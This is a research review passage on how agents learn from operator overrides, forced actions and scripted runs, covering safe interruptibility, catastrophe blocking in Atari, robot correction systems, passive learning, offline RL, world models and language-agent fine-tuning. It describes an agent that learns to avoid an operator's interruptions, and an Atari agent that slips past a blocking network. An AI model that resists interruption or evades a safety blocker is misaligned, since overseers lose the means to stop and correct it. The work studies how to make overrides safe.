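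The designer also has to classify every cause of interference correctly. If a robot's motor is failing and the log contains only the moves its wheels made, Q-learning will never discover the fault. Remembering AIXI, which treats every forced move as its own, would also miss it. If a human is correcting a car and the log contains the actions the car selected rather than the human's corrections, the car learns that cliffs are safe.

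### Interruptions that leave no trace

Orseau and Armstrong want an operator to be able to override a learning agent repeatedly without the agent learning to prevent or seek these interruptions. They call a policy safely interruptible if, even after many interruptions, it tends towards the best behaviour for a world in which nobody interrupts it again.

They show what can otherwise go wrong with an agent that moves between two states. In the first state, it can earn 0.9 and stay, or earn 1 and move to the second. There it can earn another 1, but at least half the time the operator forces it to take an action that earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.5, always taking the reward of 1 would be worth 2 without interruptions but at most 1.75 with them, while staying put is worth 1.8. An agent that takes the interruptions into account therefore learns to avoid the override by staying in the first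 state, where it gets no more evidence about the second.

Q-learning is safely interruptible, but ordinary Sarsa is not. Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by having it update with an action drawn from its own policy, which Langlois and Everitt later called virtual Sarsa. They warn that discarding the interrupted episodes, though simpler, is likely to introduce its own bias. They also prove a version of the result for an idealised agent that explores every deterministic computable environment. AIXI explores too little to be a good candidate.

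The guarantee requires a stop button that sometimes fails. If the button always worked, the agent might never find out what the interruptions prevent. In one proposed schedule, the button works with probability 1 − c/log t at step t. With c = 1 and natural logarithms, it works 93 percent of the time after a million steps. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but slows the agent's learning about what the button prevents. The proof for Q-learning also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so a car at the foot of the cliff would have to be able to get back to the top. The theorem therefore doesn't cover dangers that destroy the agent.

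The claim that interruptions leave no trace is about the agent's eventual behaviour, since an interrupted Q-learner still updates on every forced step. The theorem assumes an agent that keeps trying every action, and such an agent would discover that a bridge is sound without being forced across it. The theorem doesn't cover a robot that never crosses by choice, and a forced crossing could correct that robot's mistaken belief that the bridge is unsafe.

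An agent should learn from some interruptions. If the operator stops a robot for an hour every night at 2 a.m., the robot should plan its work so that the pause does little harm. Orseau and Armstrong want an agent that prepares for such a pause without resisting it, and suspect this may need a completely different solution.

### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

In an early experiment, *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to keep an agent from ever seeing the outcome it was supposed to avoid. They slowed down three Atari games and had a human watch the agent for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent selected a catastrophic action, the human sent the game a safe one instead and gave the agent a penalty. A second network, trained on the human's decisions, then did the blocking for another 12 to 24 hours. The researchers chose the catastrophes, such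 as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong or losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With blocking, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

The penalties taught the agent to avoid the blocked actions, but not permanently. A Pong agent that had mastered the game still attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 episodes. The probability it gave to the blocked action kept drifting between one in a billion and three in ten. When Saunders and colleagues froze the network and made the agent always take its most probable action, the attempts stopped, which strongly suggests that continued training was making it forget. Agents that were penalized but not blocked never stopped causing catastrophes.

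In Road Runner, a player can score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating an easy level. After 16 million frames, one agent found a way to die in the top right corner of the screen that an early version of the blocking network didn't recognise. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in that network's training labels, and deaths fell by a factor of 20.

Human attention was the main limit. Labelling for Pong took 0.8 seconds per observation, and the agent attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations, so collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes took about four hours. An agent that was already careful would have attempted one in 100,000 observations, and collecting as many examples would have taken 110 days.

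A supervisor's imperfect knowledge is less of a problem. Suppose the supervisor's estimate of each action's value is off by at most β. Abel and colleagues prove that if the supervisor blocks only actions that look more than 2β worse than the best one, it never blocks the agent's best action, and every action it still allows is at most 4β worse than the best.

Saunders and colleagues noted that a model-free agent must try a catastrophic action, or a similar one, to learn that it is bad. An agent with a good world model might work this out from safe experience, much as chemists avoid some substances that nobody has ever been exposed to.

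### Robots that learn from corrections

Modern robot systems use overrides mainly to speed up learning. HIL-SERL, the robot-arm system with human takeovers, logs the human's action, but its value update draws the next action from the robot's own policy, as in virtual Sarsa. In principle, the robot should therefore learn what the human's actions do without coming to expect more help. But the convergence proofs cover only tables of separate values, and HIL-SERL uses neural networks, in which changing one estimate shifts others.

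*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* reports that robots trained with reinforcement learning and human corrections reached 100 percent success on every task, including fitting computer memory into a slot and assembling a car dashboard. Training took one to two and a half hours in most cases. Imitation learners averaged 49.7 percent, although on most tasks they had as many training episodes and human corrections. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the same reinforcement learning method succeeded 48 percent of the time on the memory task and never on the dashboard.

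Corrections can also create a false belief about the mistake they correct. Suppose a robot grips a plug badly. Alone, it would succeed 20 percent of the time, but a human steps in and raises the success rate to 95 percent. A value function trained on the recorded results will rate the bad grip at 0.95. The log is accurate and includes the executed actions, but the human is responsible for part of the success. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in an earlier method that learns from recorded totals of reward.

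RECAP, a method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, seems open to the same error. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A separate value function predicts how many steps remain until the task succeeds. It learns from the outcomes of whole episodes, possibly including ones a human rescued, so its predictions reflect the combined performance of robot and human. RECAP then labels each action "positive" if it improved on the prediction by enough and "negative" otherwise, and trains the model on all of the actions with their labels. In use, the robot is told to act in the "positive" way.

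Human corrections always get the positive label, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable if experts always correct well, but Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people often don't. In their study with simulated robots, the corrections were worse than demonstrations, and the fully trained robots preferred other actions with higher estimated values in the same situations. Expert operators of real robots may do better, though Amin and colleagues admit that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality.

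RECAP more than doubled how many times per hour the robot could make espresso or fold varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success exceeded 90 percent on every task except the varied laundry. The main experiments don't isolate how much of the improvement came from corrections. In one test without corrections, the robot learned to fold a shirt with its collar facing up and succeeded 97 percent of the time.

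The newest systems use corrections more cautiously. ReF-HIL records who was in control at every step. When a human takes over, it pushes the values of up to ten preceding robot actions below the value of a reference action learned from successful human experience. If the human marks a situation as hopeless, the system trains the situation's value directly to that of certain failure. Across five tasks with a real arm, final success rates were between 91.7 and 100 percent, and the robot reached 90 percent after 18 to 63 minutes of active training. But lowering the values of up to ten actions is a crude rule, because people tend to react to a stall and not to a single bad move, so some of those actions may have been harmless.

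ReF-HIL also puts a "fence" around the actions that humans have demonstrated. It scores every action outside the fence below the reference action, regardless of the values it has learned. This guards against extrapolation error, a wrong estimate for actions that are rare or absent in the data, but it also gives low scores to good actions that no human has shown. A delivery robot with such a fence would avoid a safe bridge until an operator drove it across.

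Q-OIL, a system by Teegavarapu and colleagues, adds a reward bonus to steps on which a person intervened. The bonus could easily teach a robot to make mistakes, because it would make the moments before a takeover look valuable, including the error that caused it. Q-OIL prevents this with two value functions. One learns only from the task's real rewards. The other adds the bonus but takes its estimates of future reward from the first, so the bonus can't spread backwards to the error. When the researchers merged the two functions, larger bonuses made the robot perform worse. As corrections become rare, so do the bonuses, and the two sets of values converge.

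Q-OIL succeeded more often than a method that combined imitation and reinforcement learning on two tasks for a two-armed robot. It put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50 percent of attempts, while the other method always failed. It poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70 percent of attempts, compared with 30 percent for the other method. The second comparison involved only ten attempts per method.

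Two other systems also assume that human corrections are unreliable. *BEE* (2026) trains a model to predict how a human would correct a proposed movement, and how consistently. The robot stays close to the human's corrections where they agree and has more freedom where they vary. BEE averaged a 91.2 percent success rate over four tasks, compared with 57.5 and 42.1 percent for two rival methods. But a robot could predict its supervisor's corrections perfectly without learning why they were necessary. *ROVE* (2026) deals with humanoid robots, which are so hard to steer that the human's moves are often hesitant or wrong. It learns a value function from this mixed experience and uses it to improve the robot's policy.

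### Better predictions or better performance

The main results for all these systems are success rates, speed and the amount of human help. These measure performance, which can improve even if no mistaken prediction is corrected.

The HIL-SERL paper examines how a robot's value function changed as it learned to insert a memory module into a slot. The researchers added small random changes to the robot's actions and recorded how much the estimated values varied. As training went on, positions on the way to the slot gained higher values, and the values there became more sensitive to a wrong move. The robot had evidently become more definite about which moves mattered, but the paper's plots don't compare the estimated values with how often those moves succeeded.

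Amin and colleagues plotted RECAP's predictions over one successful and one failed episode. Predicted progress fell at visible mistakes and rose when the work went well. This is some evidence that the predictions are accurate, but it doesn't show whether human corrections made them accurate.

The large gap between HIL-SERL and imitation suggests that learning from outcomes adds something to copying. However, the reinforcement learner also learned from its own attempts between corrections. The overrides may have helped mostly by putting the robot in positions from which it could learn the rest through practice.

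A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Before an override, the researchers could record the robot's values for the action it selected and the action the human forced. After training, they could put the robot back in the same position, have it start with each action 50 times and finish the task alone, and compare its success rates with its new values. If the robot valued the bad grip on the plug at 0.95 but succeeded with it only 20 percent of the time, its belief would be false. A training curve that counts rescued episodes as successes would not show this error.

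## Why do neural networks learn badly from experience another agent generated?

A neural network computes all its values from the same weights, so training it on a forced bridge crossing also shifts its estimates for turning left or driving into the water. A learner that keeps its values in a table would change only the value for the crossing. An agent that chooses its own actions soon tries whatever it overrates and discovers the mistake. If another agent generates all of its experience, it can't test its estimates this way, and the errors can grow.

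### Two kittens and two networks

In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether animals can learn to use their eyes while something else moves them. They reared kittens in the dark and placed pairs of them in a lighted carousel for three hours a day over eight weeks. One kitten walked while a mechanism pulled the other along, so both saw much the same things. Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo (2020), in *Rediscovering Richard Held*, recount that only the kittens that had walked could then tell the shallow side of a "visual cliff" from the apparent drop. In a follow-up, kittens that used one eye while walking and the other while riding later passed the test only with the eye they had used while walking.

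It is still unclear what the passive kittens lacked. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* points out that they may have seen perfectly well without learning to connect sight to movement. Other researchers had trouble replicating the result, and one team suspected that the passive kittens had just paid less attention. That team gave kittens that couldn't walk something interesting to watch, such as toy cars on a track, or let them start their own cart by moving their heads. These kittens passed the test.

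Neural networks allow a cleaner experiment because two of them can train on exactly the same data. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) ran an early version with a simulated hopping robot. Two agents learned from one shared store of experience, but only one added to it. The agent that added nothing did much worse in every trial.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested this systematically in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a setup they modelled on the kitten experiment and called tandem learning. Two networks of the same design start with different random weights. The active network plays an Atari game, and both networks train on that experience with a form of Q-learning, using the same batches in the same order. The passive network plays only when the researchers test it. It usually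 failed to learn adequately, even though the same data was sufficient for the active network.

After 100 million steps of training, the two networks disagreed about the best action in more than 75 percent of states, on average across 57 games. They tended to agree on the value of the action the active network usually took, but they agreed less on the values of the alternatives. In about 12 of the games, the passive network greatly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew during training. Disagreement isn't always harmful. The passive network did fairly well in Pong, where many moves have no lasting consequences.

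In another version, the researchers trained an agent for a while, copied it, and froze the original, which kept playing while the copy trained on its games. The copy therefore started out playing well and had an endless supply of data from its own initial policy. Its play still got worse rapidly in all but the easiest games.

When 10 to 20 percent of the passive network's training data came from its own play, the gap shrank markedly, and when half did, the gap disappeared.

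### Bootstrapping, coverage and generalisation

Ostrovski and colleagues suspected three causes and tested them separately. One was bootstrapping, in which a learner uses its own estimates as training targets. Q-learning bases its targets partly on the next action with the highest estimated value, which may be one that nobody ever took. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that an untried action can have the highest estimate just because its random starting value was high. The false value then spreads to actions that the data cover well.

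To test this, the researchers calculated the passive network's targets from the active network's estimates. The overestimation disappeared, but the passive network still learned effectively only in the easiest games. In a stricter test, they removed bootstrapping by training a copy of a good agent to predict the total reward that had actually followed each recorded move. Its predictions for those moves became accurate, but its play collapsed because it was wrong about moves that the records rarely contained. Bootstrapping therefore makes the problem worse but doesn't cause it.

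The second possible cause was that the data covered too few alternative actions. When the active network made more random moves during training, the passive network came closer to its level. The game also sometimes repeated the previous move at random, but this didn't narrow the gap, presumably because it added few new actions to the data. A larger store of past experience delayed the passive network's decline but mostly didn't prevent it. Extra training on the same data made the passive network play worse, so too little training was not the cause.

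The third was function approximation, in which the network fills gaps in the data by generalising from what it has seen. Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive network some of the active network's layers and trained only the rest. The more layers the two shared, the better the passive network played, and it matched the active network when only its last layer was trained separately. They also trained a passive network to copy the active network's values for every action, including those not taken. This greatly reduced the performance gap and closed it in some games, so the passive network had been capable of good play but had lacked information about the alternatives. Tests with networks of different sizes are harder to interpret, because the paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on the effects of width and depth.

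The best explanation is that the network generalises wrongly where it has little data, and nothing corrects its mistakes. Fujimoto and colleagues had already called this kind of mistake extrapolation error. They noted that it can help an agent that chooses its own actions, because overrating an unfamiliar action leads the agent to try it.

### What a few forced crossings do to the alternatives

Forcing an agent to take one action can make its estimates for the other actions worse, even in a very simple network. Suppose the delivery robot estimates the value of each action at the river by adding a number for the place, which all the actions share, to a separate number for the action. The shared number starts at 0, and the separate numbers are 0.2 for crossing, 0.5 for the road and 0.3 for wading. Wading is really worth 0, because the water would ruin the robot.

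The operator forces several crossings, and training on them alone raises the network's value for crossing by 0.7, to 0.9. That value is the sum of two numbers. Standard training changes both equally, so each rises by 0.35.

| Action | Estimate before | Estimate after | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Road | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| Wade | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 |

The robot's belief about the bridge is now correct, but the robot rates wading above the true value of the road, and nobody has ever waded. The next road trip will lower the estimate for the road, and it will also lower the estimate for wading by a smaller amount, because the two estimates share a number. The rest of the error will remain until the robot tries wading or someone forces it to. In a real network, the estimates share millions of numbers in far less predictable ways, so a forced action could raise or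 lower the estimates for its alternatives.

An operator can reduce the damage by forcing varied actions, including harmless bad moves, since random moves helped the passive Atari players. Letting the agent act for itself between forced actions also helps. The tandem results are therefore more worrying for long runs of scripted rollouts or demonstrations than for an occasional override, which leaves most of the data self-generated. But if the agent normally avoids the situation where the operator intervened, its own data may contain little information about it.

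### A weight of one billionth

Some learners also give forced actions very little weight on purpose. Suppose crossing the bridge takes three moves (on, over and off), and the robot's policy would select each with probability 0.001. The operator forces all three with certainty. The importance ratio of each move is

π(a | s) / μ(a | s) = 0.001 / 1 = 0.001,

where π is the robot's policy and μ is the rule that produced the data. For a sequence of moves, the ratios multiply, so the whole crossing gets a weight of 0.001³, or one billionth.

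The weight was designed to estimate how much reward the robot can expect if it keeps behaving as it does now. A low weight on the operator's evidence is correct for that purpose, because a robot that hardly ever crosses the bridge gets hardly any of its reward from crossing. But an operator who wants to correct the robot's belief about the bridge cares about what would happen if the robot did cross, and the weight is wrong for estimating that. A learner that evaluates only its current policy may therefore make almost no use of the demonstration that the bridge holds.

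Ratios can also be very large. If the robot would take an action with probability 0.9 and the data's source took it with probability 0.01, the ratio is 90, and three such actions in a row get a weight of 729,000. A single lucky episode could then outweigh everything else in the log. *Safe and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Munos et al., 2016) prevents this with a method called Retrace, which truncates every ratio at 1. Truncation only lowers weights, so the 90 becomes 1 but the forced move's 0.001 doesn't change.

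A designer could also set a minimum weight, say 0.1, so that forced moves counted for more. But Munos and colleagues prove that their method converges to the correct values only for weights between zero and the true ratio, which here is 0.001. With a minimum of 0.1, the estimate might no longer describe the robot's own policy.

How much the robot learns depends on the method. Retrace estimates the value of each action, and the first action in a sequence carries no ratio, so the robot learns in full from the immediate result of driving onto the bridge. The result of the second move affects that first estimate with a weight of 0.001, and the result of the third with a weight of one millionth. If the reward comes only on the far bank, it has almost no effect on the estimate. One-step Q-learning needs no ratio because it looks ahead using its own estimates instead of the recorded moves.

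*IMPALA* (2018) introduced V-trace, which estimates the value of a state rather than an action, so even the first forced move gets the low weight. V-trace limits large ratios in two places. The limit on the weight of each step's correction affects which values the learner ends up with, and the limit on the weights that carry corrections back to earlier steps affects how fast it learns. Neither limit raises a small ratio. *Learning Expected Emphatic Traces for Deep RL* (2021) describes V-trace as very successful when the data come from a policy only mildly different from the learner's, but a forced crossing clearly comes from a policy that differs more than that. Once a small ratio has cut the link to later steps, those steps can't restore it, and *Improving the Efficiency of Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning by Accounting for Past Decisions* (2021) notes that this can slow learning.

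Weighting also can't supply missing data. If the operator always crosses, the log has no data on what happens in the 99.9 percent of cases in which the robot would have done something else. *Reinforcement Learning* reports that V-trace needs some fresh data from the current policy mixed in to keep its estimates from varying too much. This fits the tandem result, though for a different reason.

A world model that only predicts the next observation doesn't need importance ratios if it sees the full state, which the robot at the icy bridge doesn't. Each forced crossing then counts as one complete observation of what happens on a crossing. Rarity can still be a problem, because a network trained on three crossings and 100,000 road trips can learn almost nothing from the crossings and still have a very low average error.

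### Pessimism and later practice

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of records without acting. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), existing algorithms trained on records of a single player's Atari games generally did worse than that player. Fujimoto and colleagues addressed the problem by restricting the agent to actions similar to those in the records. The restricted agent learned successfully from expert data, on which the ordinary method had failed because it soon began choosing actions the expert never took.

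Later methods mostly rely on pessimism. They subtract a penalty from each estimated value,

Q̃(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − Γ(s, a),

where Q̂ is the ordinary estimate and the penalty Γ is large for actions that the data cover poorly. This would stop the robot from wading on the strength of a false 0.65. But *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the theory, acknowledges that a pessimistic agent also avoids poorly covered actions that are actually good.

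That is a serious drawback for an operator trying to correct undue pessimism. Suppose the penalty after n tries is 1/√n, and the road is so familiar that its penalty is close to zero. If the ordinary estimate for crossing the bridge is 0.9, then after three forced crossings the pessimistic estimate is 0.9 − 0.58 = 0.32, still below the road's 0.5. The operator would have to force seven crossings before the robot preferred the bridge.

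One response is to train offline first and then let the agent practise, which researchers call offline-to-online training. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that a value function carried over from offline training can stay too pessimistic during practice, because records of mediocre behaviour contain many low rewards and bootstrapping spreads these to other states and actions. Keeping the policy but training a new value function from scratch gave more accurate estimates. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a second value function and trains it on newly collected data before the main practice phase, since an untrained one can do harm at first.

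These results suggest that an agent's policy can be worth keeping even when its value estimates are not. After a long period of scripted experience, it might help for the operator to reset those estimates when handing control back to the agent, though nobody seems to have tested this for overrides.

### World models that expect success

The tandem effect has also appeared in agents that learn a world model, even though the facts a world model learns don't depend on anyone's policy. In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested DreamerV3, which learns a world model and then trains its policy entirely on the model's predictions. Across 31 tasks, passive agents tended to do worse than the active agents whose data they used. Because a passive agent couldn't check its predictions, its policy learned to exploit the model's mistakes.

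In a simple maze, places along the active agent's final route appeared a median of 650 times in the data. Places along the passive agent's route appeared about 55 times, so that agent had entered areas where its model was unreliable. Passive agents given the active agent's world model still fell short, badly in some tasks and only slightly in others, so a faulty world model was only part of the problem.

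Training passive agents on records of expert behaviour alone made them even worse, because experts visit so few kinds of situation. Adding exploratory data helped. Letting the agent collect about 10 percent of its data itself restored performance to the active agent's level. A version that collected data only when its predictions were unusually bad needed to collect 5.67 percent on average. This is a reason for an operator with a limited number of scripted rollouts to use some on situations where the agent's predictions fail, and fewer on perfect deliveries.

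Robot world models are now often video generators, which show what a robot's camera would see after a given series of movements. They are trained mostly on successes. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen et al., 2026) tested 12 model configurations on actions that should fail, such as gripping too weakly or letting go too early, and scored how often each predicted the failure. Further training on successful tasks raised the task completion score of a 2-billion-parameter DreamDojo model from 14 to 92, but lowered its failure-prediction score from 48.7 to 23.1. Using a larger model did not help, as the 14-billion-parameter version scored only 12.8 on failure prediction with or without the extra training. The best failure-prediction score was 87.2, from a model that takes written instructions instead of exact movements.

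A model can make this mistake while fitting its data perfectly. If the records contain only one action in each situation, the model can predict the outcome from the first image alone, without using the action. More generally, the survey *World Models* (2026) notes that several models can fit the same records equally well but make completely different predictions about actions nobody took. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, call one form of the problem counterfactual collapse, in which the predicted futures look plausible but barely differ between actions. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) reports better results, showing generated videos in which its model correctly distinguishes failing movements from successful ones, but selected examples are weaker evidence than a systematic test.

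The most direct evidence that forced actions can repair such a model comes from Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*. They took successful demonstrations, kept each one's opening and altered the later movements, for instance by tilting the wrist or loosening the grip. They ran the altered versions from the same starting point and trained the model on recordings of the results, including runs that still succeeded. In this report's terms, these were scripted rollouts that differed from a known success in one respect.

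In one set of simulated tasks, a model before this training gave about 80 percent of failed actions values like those of successful actions. Afterwards, four separately trained versions did so for 30 to 43 percent. On a real robot arm, the figure fell from 90 to 33 percent, but that result is based on only 30 failed actions.

Some of the improvement could have come from the model predicting failure more often for all actions, so Xu and colleagues also checked its predictions for successful ones. In the version with the lowest figure, false alarms (successful actions predicted to fail) rose from 31 to 38 percent, but the model had become much better at telling successes from failures. The choice of forced actions also mattered. With the number of failures matched, the average values of successful and failing actions differed by 0.124 when the failures came from altered demonstrations, but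 by only 0.014 when they came from the robot's own fresh attempts. Self-generated data is therefore not always the best remedy, because contrasting two actions from the same starting point can teach a model more about what the action contributes.

The repair helped on two sets of tasks for which the model had seen no altered demonstrations, but on a third the model remained close to guessing. Better predictions also didn't guarantee better behaviour. In a simulated kitchen, the training that produced the largest gap in values initially cut the robot's success at opening a drawer from 28 of 30 attempts to 17. With longer training, success recovered to 26, but the gap in values halved.

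*Beyond the Happy Path* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens to an object when a grasp goes wrong. The researchers compared five existing world models with a baseline that repeated the first image. The best model's error in tracking the object was only 10.4 percent lower than the baseline's, and two models did worse than the baseline. The researchers then simulated tens of thousands of grasps with small errors in position, angle or timing, and trained three of the models on a mixture of failures and successes.

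With some extra training signals from the simulator, one of these models reduced its error by 28.2 percent overall and by 35 percent on objects it had not seen in training. Its error in predicting how the outcomes of two different actions would differ fell by 43.3 percent. Failed grasps mainly taught it how objects slide and tip, while successful grasps were better for teaching it that a firmly held object stays put. DreamDojo, however, became better at predicting the gripper's movements but worse at predicting the object's, for which its error rose by about a fifth.

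## Do demonstrations and scripted outputs change what a language model believes?

A language model can learn from a forced action by reading a record of it or by training on that record. Only training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any text.

Suppose a company uses a coding agent, a language model that works on software by typing commands into a terminal and reading the replies. The company has a command called `tidy`, which only sorts a few lines at the top of each file. The agent believes, perhaps because of the name, that `tidy` deletes files, so it never runs it and sorts the lines by hand. The operator scripts a run in which the agent lists the project's 40 files, runs `tidy`, and lists the files again, with all 40 still there.

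The second listing is essential because many terminal commands print nothing when they succeed. If the script only ran `tidy`, the reply would be empty, which the agent could expect even from a command that had just deleted everything.

### Reading the run

While the run is in the agent's context (the text it is working from), the agent can use the result. It can answer that `tidy` left the files in place, and it may well run the command again later in the session. But the next session starts from the same weights, so the false belief returns.

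The operator could paste the run into the agent's instructions every time, but this may produce only the shallow belief that Slocum and colleagues found when they put facts in a model's instructions. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put invented facts into the instructions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On simple questions, the model acted on a fact without naming the instructions as its source 9 percent of the time. Often it went along with the fact but said that it came from the instructions.

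That test is sensible for researchers who want a model to treat a planted fact as its own knowledge, but it is too strict for the coding agent, because "the log shows that all 40 files survived" is a good reason to trust `tidy`.

Training can change how a model treats what it reads. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on documents about invented facts, with the relevant fact always in the same marked place in the instructions. The model then treated new facts in that place more like its own knowledge. The rate at which it did so on simple questions rose to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after 10,000. When challenged repeatedly, it still gave up the new facts more readily than models trained on documents about them. The experiment used written statements, so it is unclear whether a log of commands would have the same effect.

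### Which words count in training

To make the correction last, the operator can add the run to the agent's fine-tuning data, a set of examples for further training. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce

L = − Σ mᵢ · log p(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁),

where yᵢ is the i-th token (a word or part of one) and p is the probability that the model gives it after reading everything before it. The mask mᵢ is 1 for tokens that count and 0 for the rest. With demonstrations, engineers usually set it to 1 for the demonstrator's reasoning and commands and to 0 for the terminal's replies. The agent therefore becomes more likely to type `tidy`, but the loss is the same whether the agent expected to see 40 files afterwards or none.

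The run may still teach the agent something indirectly. The second listing stays visible to the model, and the script continues with ordinary work instead of restoring files from a backup. An agent that learns to do the same might also stop expecting a disaster, or it might learn only the sequence of commands.

Masking replies makes sense in reinforcement learning because training makes the counted tokens of a failed run less likely. Suppose a run that includes `tidy` fails because of an unrelated bug. If the listing counted, the agent would learn that "40 files" is a less likely reply to `tidy`, which would strengthen its false belief. *ReToolSQL* (2026), a system for querying databases, masks replies for a similar reason, and also to stop the model from memorising the database. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, gives the general rule that only tokens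 the model wrote should count. Applied strictly, this rule also excludes the operator's `tidy`, so the scripted run would train neither the agent's use of the command nor the reply it expects.

But the argument is only against rewarding or punishing the model for the terminal's replies. A training program can apply the reward to the agent's own commands and separately train it to predict the replies, whether or not the run succeeded.

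| Training on the scripted run | Directly makes `tidy` more likely? | Directly corrects the expected reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on commands only | yes | no |
| Fine-tuning on commands and replies | yes | yes |
| Reinforcement learning, with `tidy` and replies masked | no | no |
| The same, plus prediction of replies | no | yes |

Training on commands alone can make an agent worse at predicting its environment. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on 50,000 terminal sessions generated by a stronger model. When only the commands counted toward the loss, the models became worse at predicting most of the terminal's output than they were before training. At first, weight changes that improved the commands also improved the predictions, but within 20 of the 781 training steps that relationship had disappeared.

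Training the models to predict the replies as well as the commands improved their predictions of the replies, including error messages. It made little difference to their success rates until the researchers added reinforcement learning. After that, the smaller model solved 7.2 percent of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of terminal skills, while the same model trained only on commands solved 5.6 percent. The larger model did slightly worse than its commands-only counterpart on single attempts (11.0 against 12.3 percent) but solved more tasks when it had 16 attempts at each (27.0 against 23.6 percent).

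The order of training also mattered. Models that first learned to predict replies and then trained on commands alone had no clear advantage. So an operator who corrects the belief about `tidy` and then returns to ordinary fine-tuning may lose some of the correction.

### Training on consequences

Several recent methods train agents on the results of their actions. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a model proposes alternatives to each action in an expert's demonstration, and a program carries out the alternatives and records the results. In one version, the model first learns to predict the results of both the expert's actions and the alternatives, then learns to imitate the expert. In another, it compares the results, writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better, and trains on the explanation together with the expert's action.

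The researchers tested three models on eight benchmarks, and both versions beat plain imitation on all of them with the same number of training steps. Learning to predict results raised a small model's success rate on a simulated shopping site from 41.8 to 60.2 percent. Writing explanations raised a larger model's success rate at planning trips from 17.2 to 32.2 percent. On the shopping site, an eighth of the demonstrations was enough to beat plain imitation trained on all of them.

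The explanations helped because the model had seen the results of the alternative actions. When it had to justify the expert's actions without seeing those results, training on its explanations lowered success on the shopping site from 47.3 to 25.0 percent.

This method would not find the mistake about `tidy` by itself, because the model proposes the alternatives and will rarely propose an action it expects to turn out badly. Including the operator's scripted run among the demonstrations would supply the missing result.

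*ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to predict terminal replies alongside GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at a task and makes the actions in the better ones more likely. Unusually, the paper also measures the agents' predictions directly, using sessions from a stronger model. GRPO alone raised Qwen3-8B's success on new tasks of a familiar kind from 34.2 to 54.9 percent but hardly changed its predictions. With ECHO, success reached 63.7 percent, and the typical probability the model gave to each correct token of a reply rose from about 75 to 93 percent. On less familiar tasks, that probability rose from about 63 to 73 percent.

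So an agent can get much better at its job without getting better at predicting what its commands do. By contrast, the padlock network's predictions improved, but its success rate barely changed.

Shrivastava and colleagues also switched off the reward and trained an agent for 100 more steps on prediction alone. At best, its success rate rose by 10 percentage points on one set of Python tasks and 5.2 points on a second, after the researchers discarded sessions with malformed commands. On a third set it fell by 3.9 points. Better predictions can therefore improve behaviour without any reward, though not reliably. Giving prediction too much weight during reinforcement learning could also make agents collapse into useless behaviour whose results were easy to predict.

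Later methods select or weight parts of the replies, and some of these choices could protect a false belief. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents PaW, a method that reduces the influence of tokens the model considers very unlikely, because many of them are random names and numbers. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the usual loss pushes that token's score up with a strength of 1 − p, and PaW's loss with a strength of p(1 − p). Suppose the coding agent gives "40" a probability of 0.01 after `tidy`. The usual strength is 0.99 and PaW's is 0.0099, so the evidence against a confident false belief gets a hundredth of its usual influence. PaW still improved performance in the paper's tests. With GRPO, it raised a small model's success on simulated household tasks from 70.0 to 77.9 percent.

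Ran, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model What Matters*, instead give more weight to replies that the model predicts badly. They also found that training on whole replies with ECHO sometimes did worse than plain reinforcement learning, so they train only on the parts of a reply that help to explain the agent's next response. A scripted run under this method should have the agent use the second listing, for example by counting the files, because the method might otherwise discard the listing as irrelevant.

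*Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method closest to deliberate correction. Before each action, the agent writes down what it believes about its environment and what it doesn't know. A program searches earlier records for relevant evidence, and a larger model uses that evidence to write a short text that fills in what the agent didn't know and corrects its unsupported beliefs. The agent then trains on the text. If the coding agent wrote "`tidy` deletes files", the search could find the scripted run, and the larger model could write that all 40 files survived.

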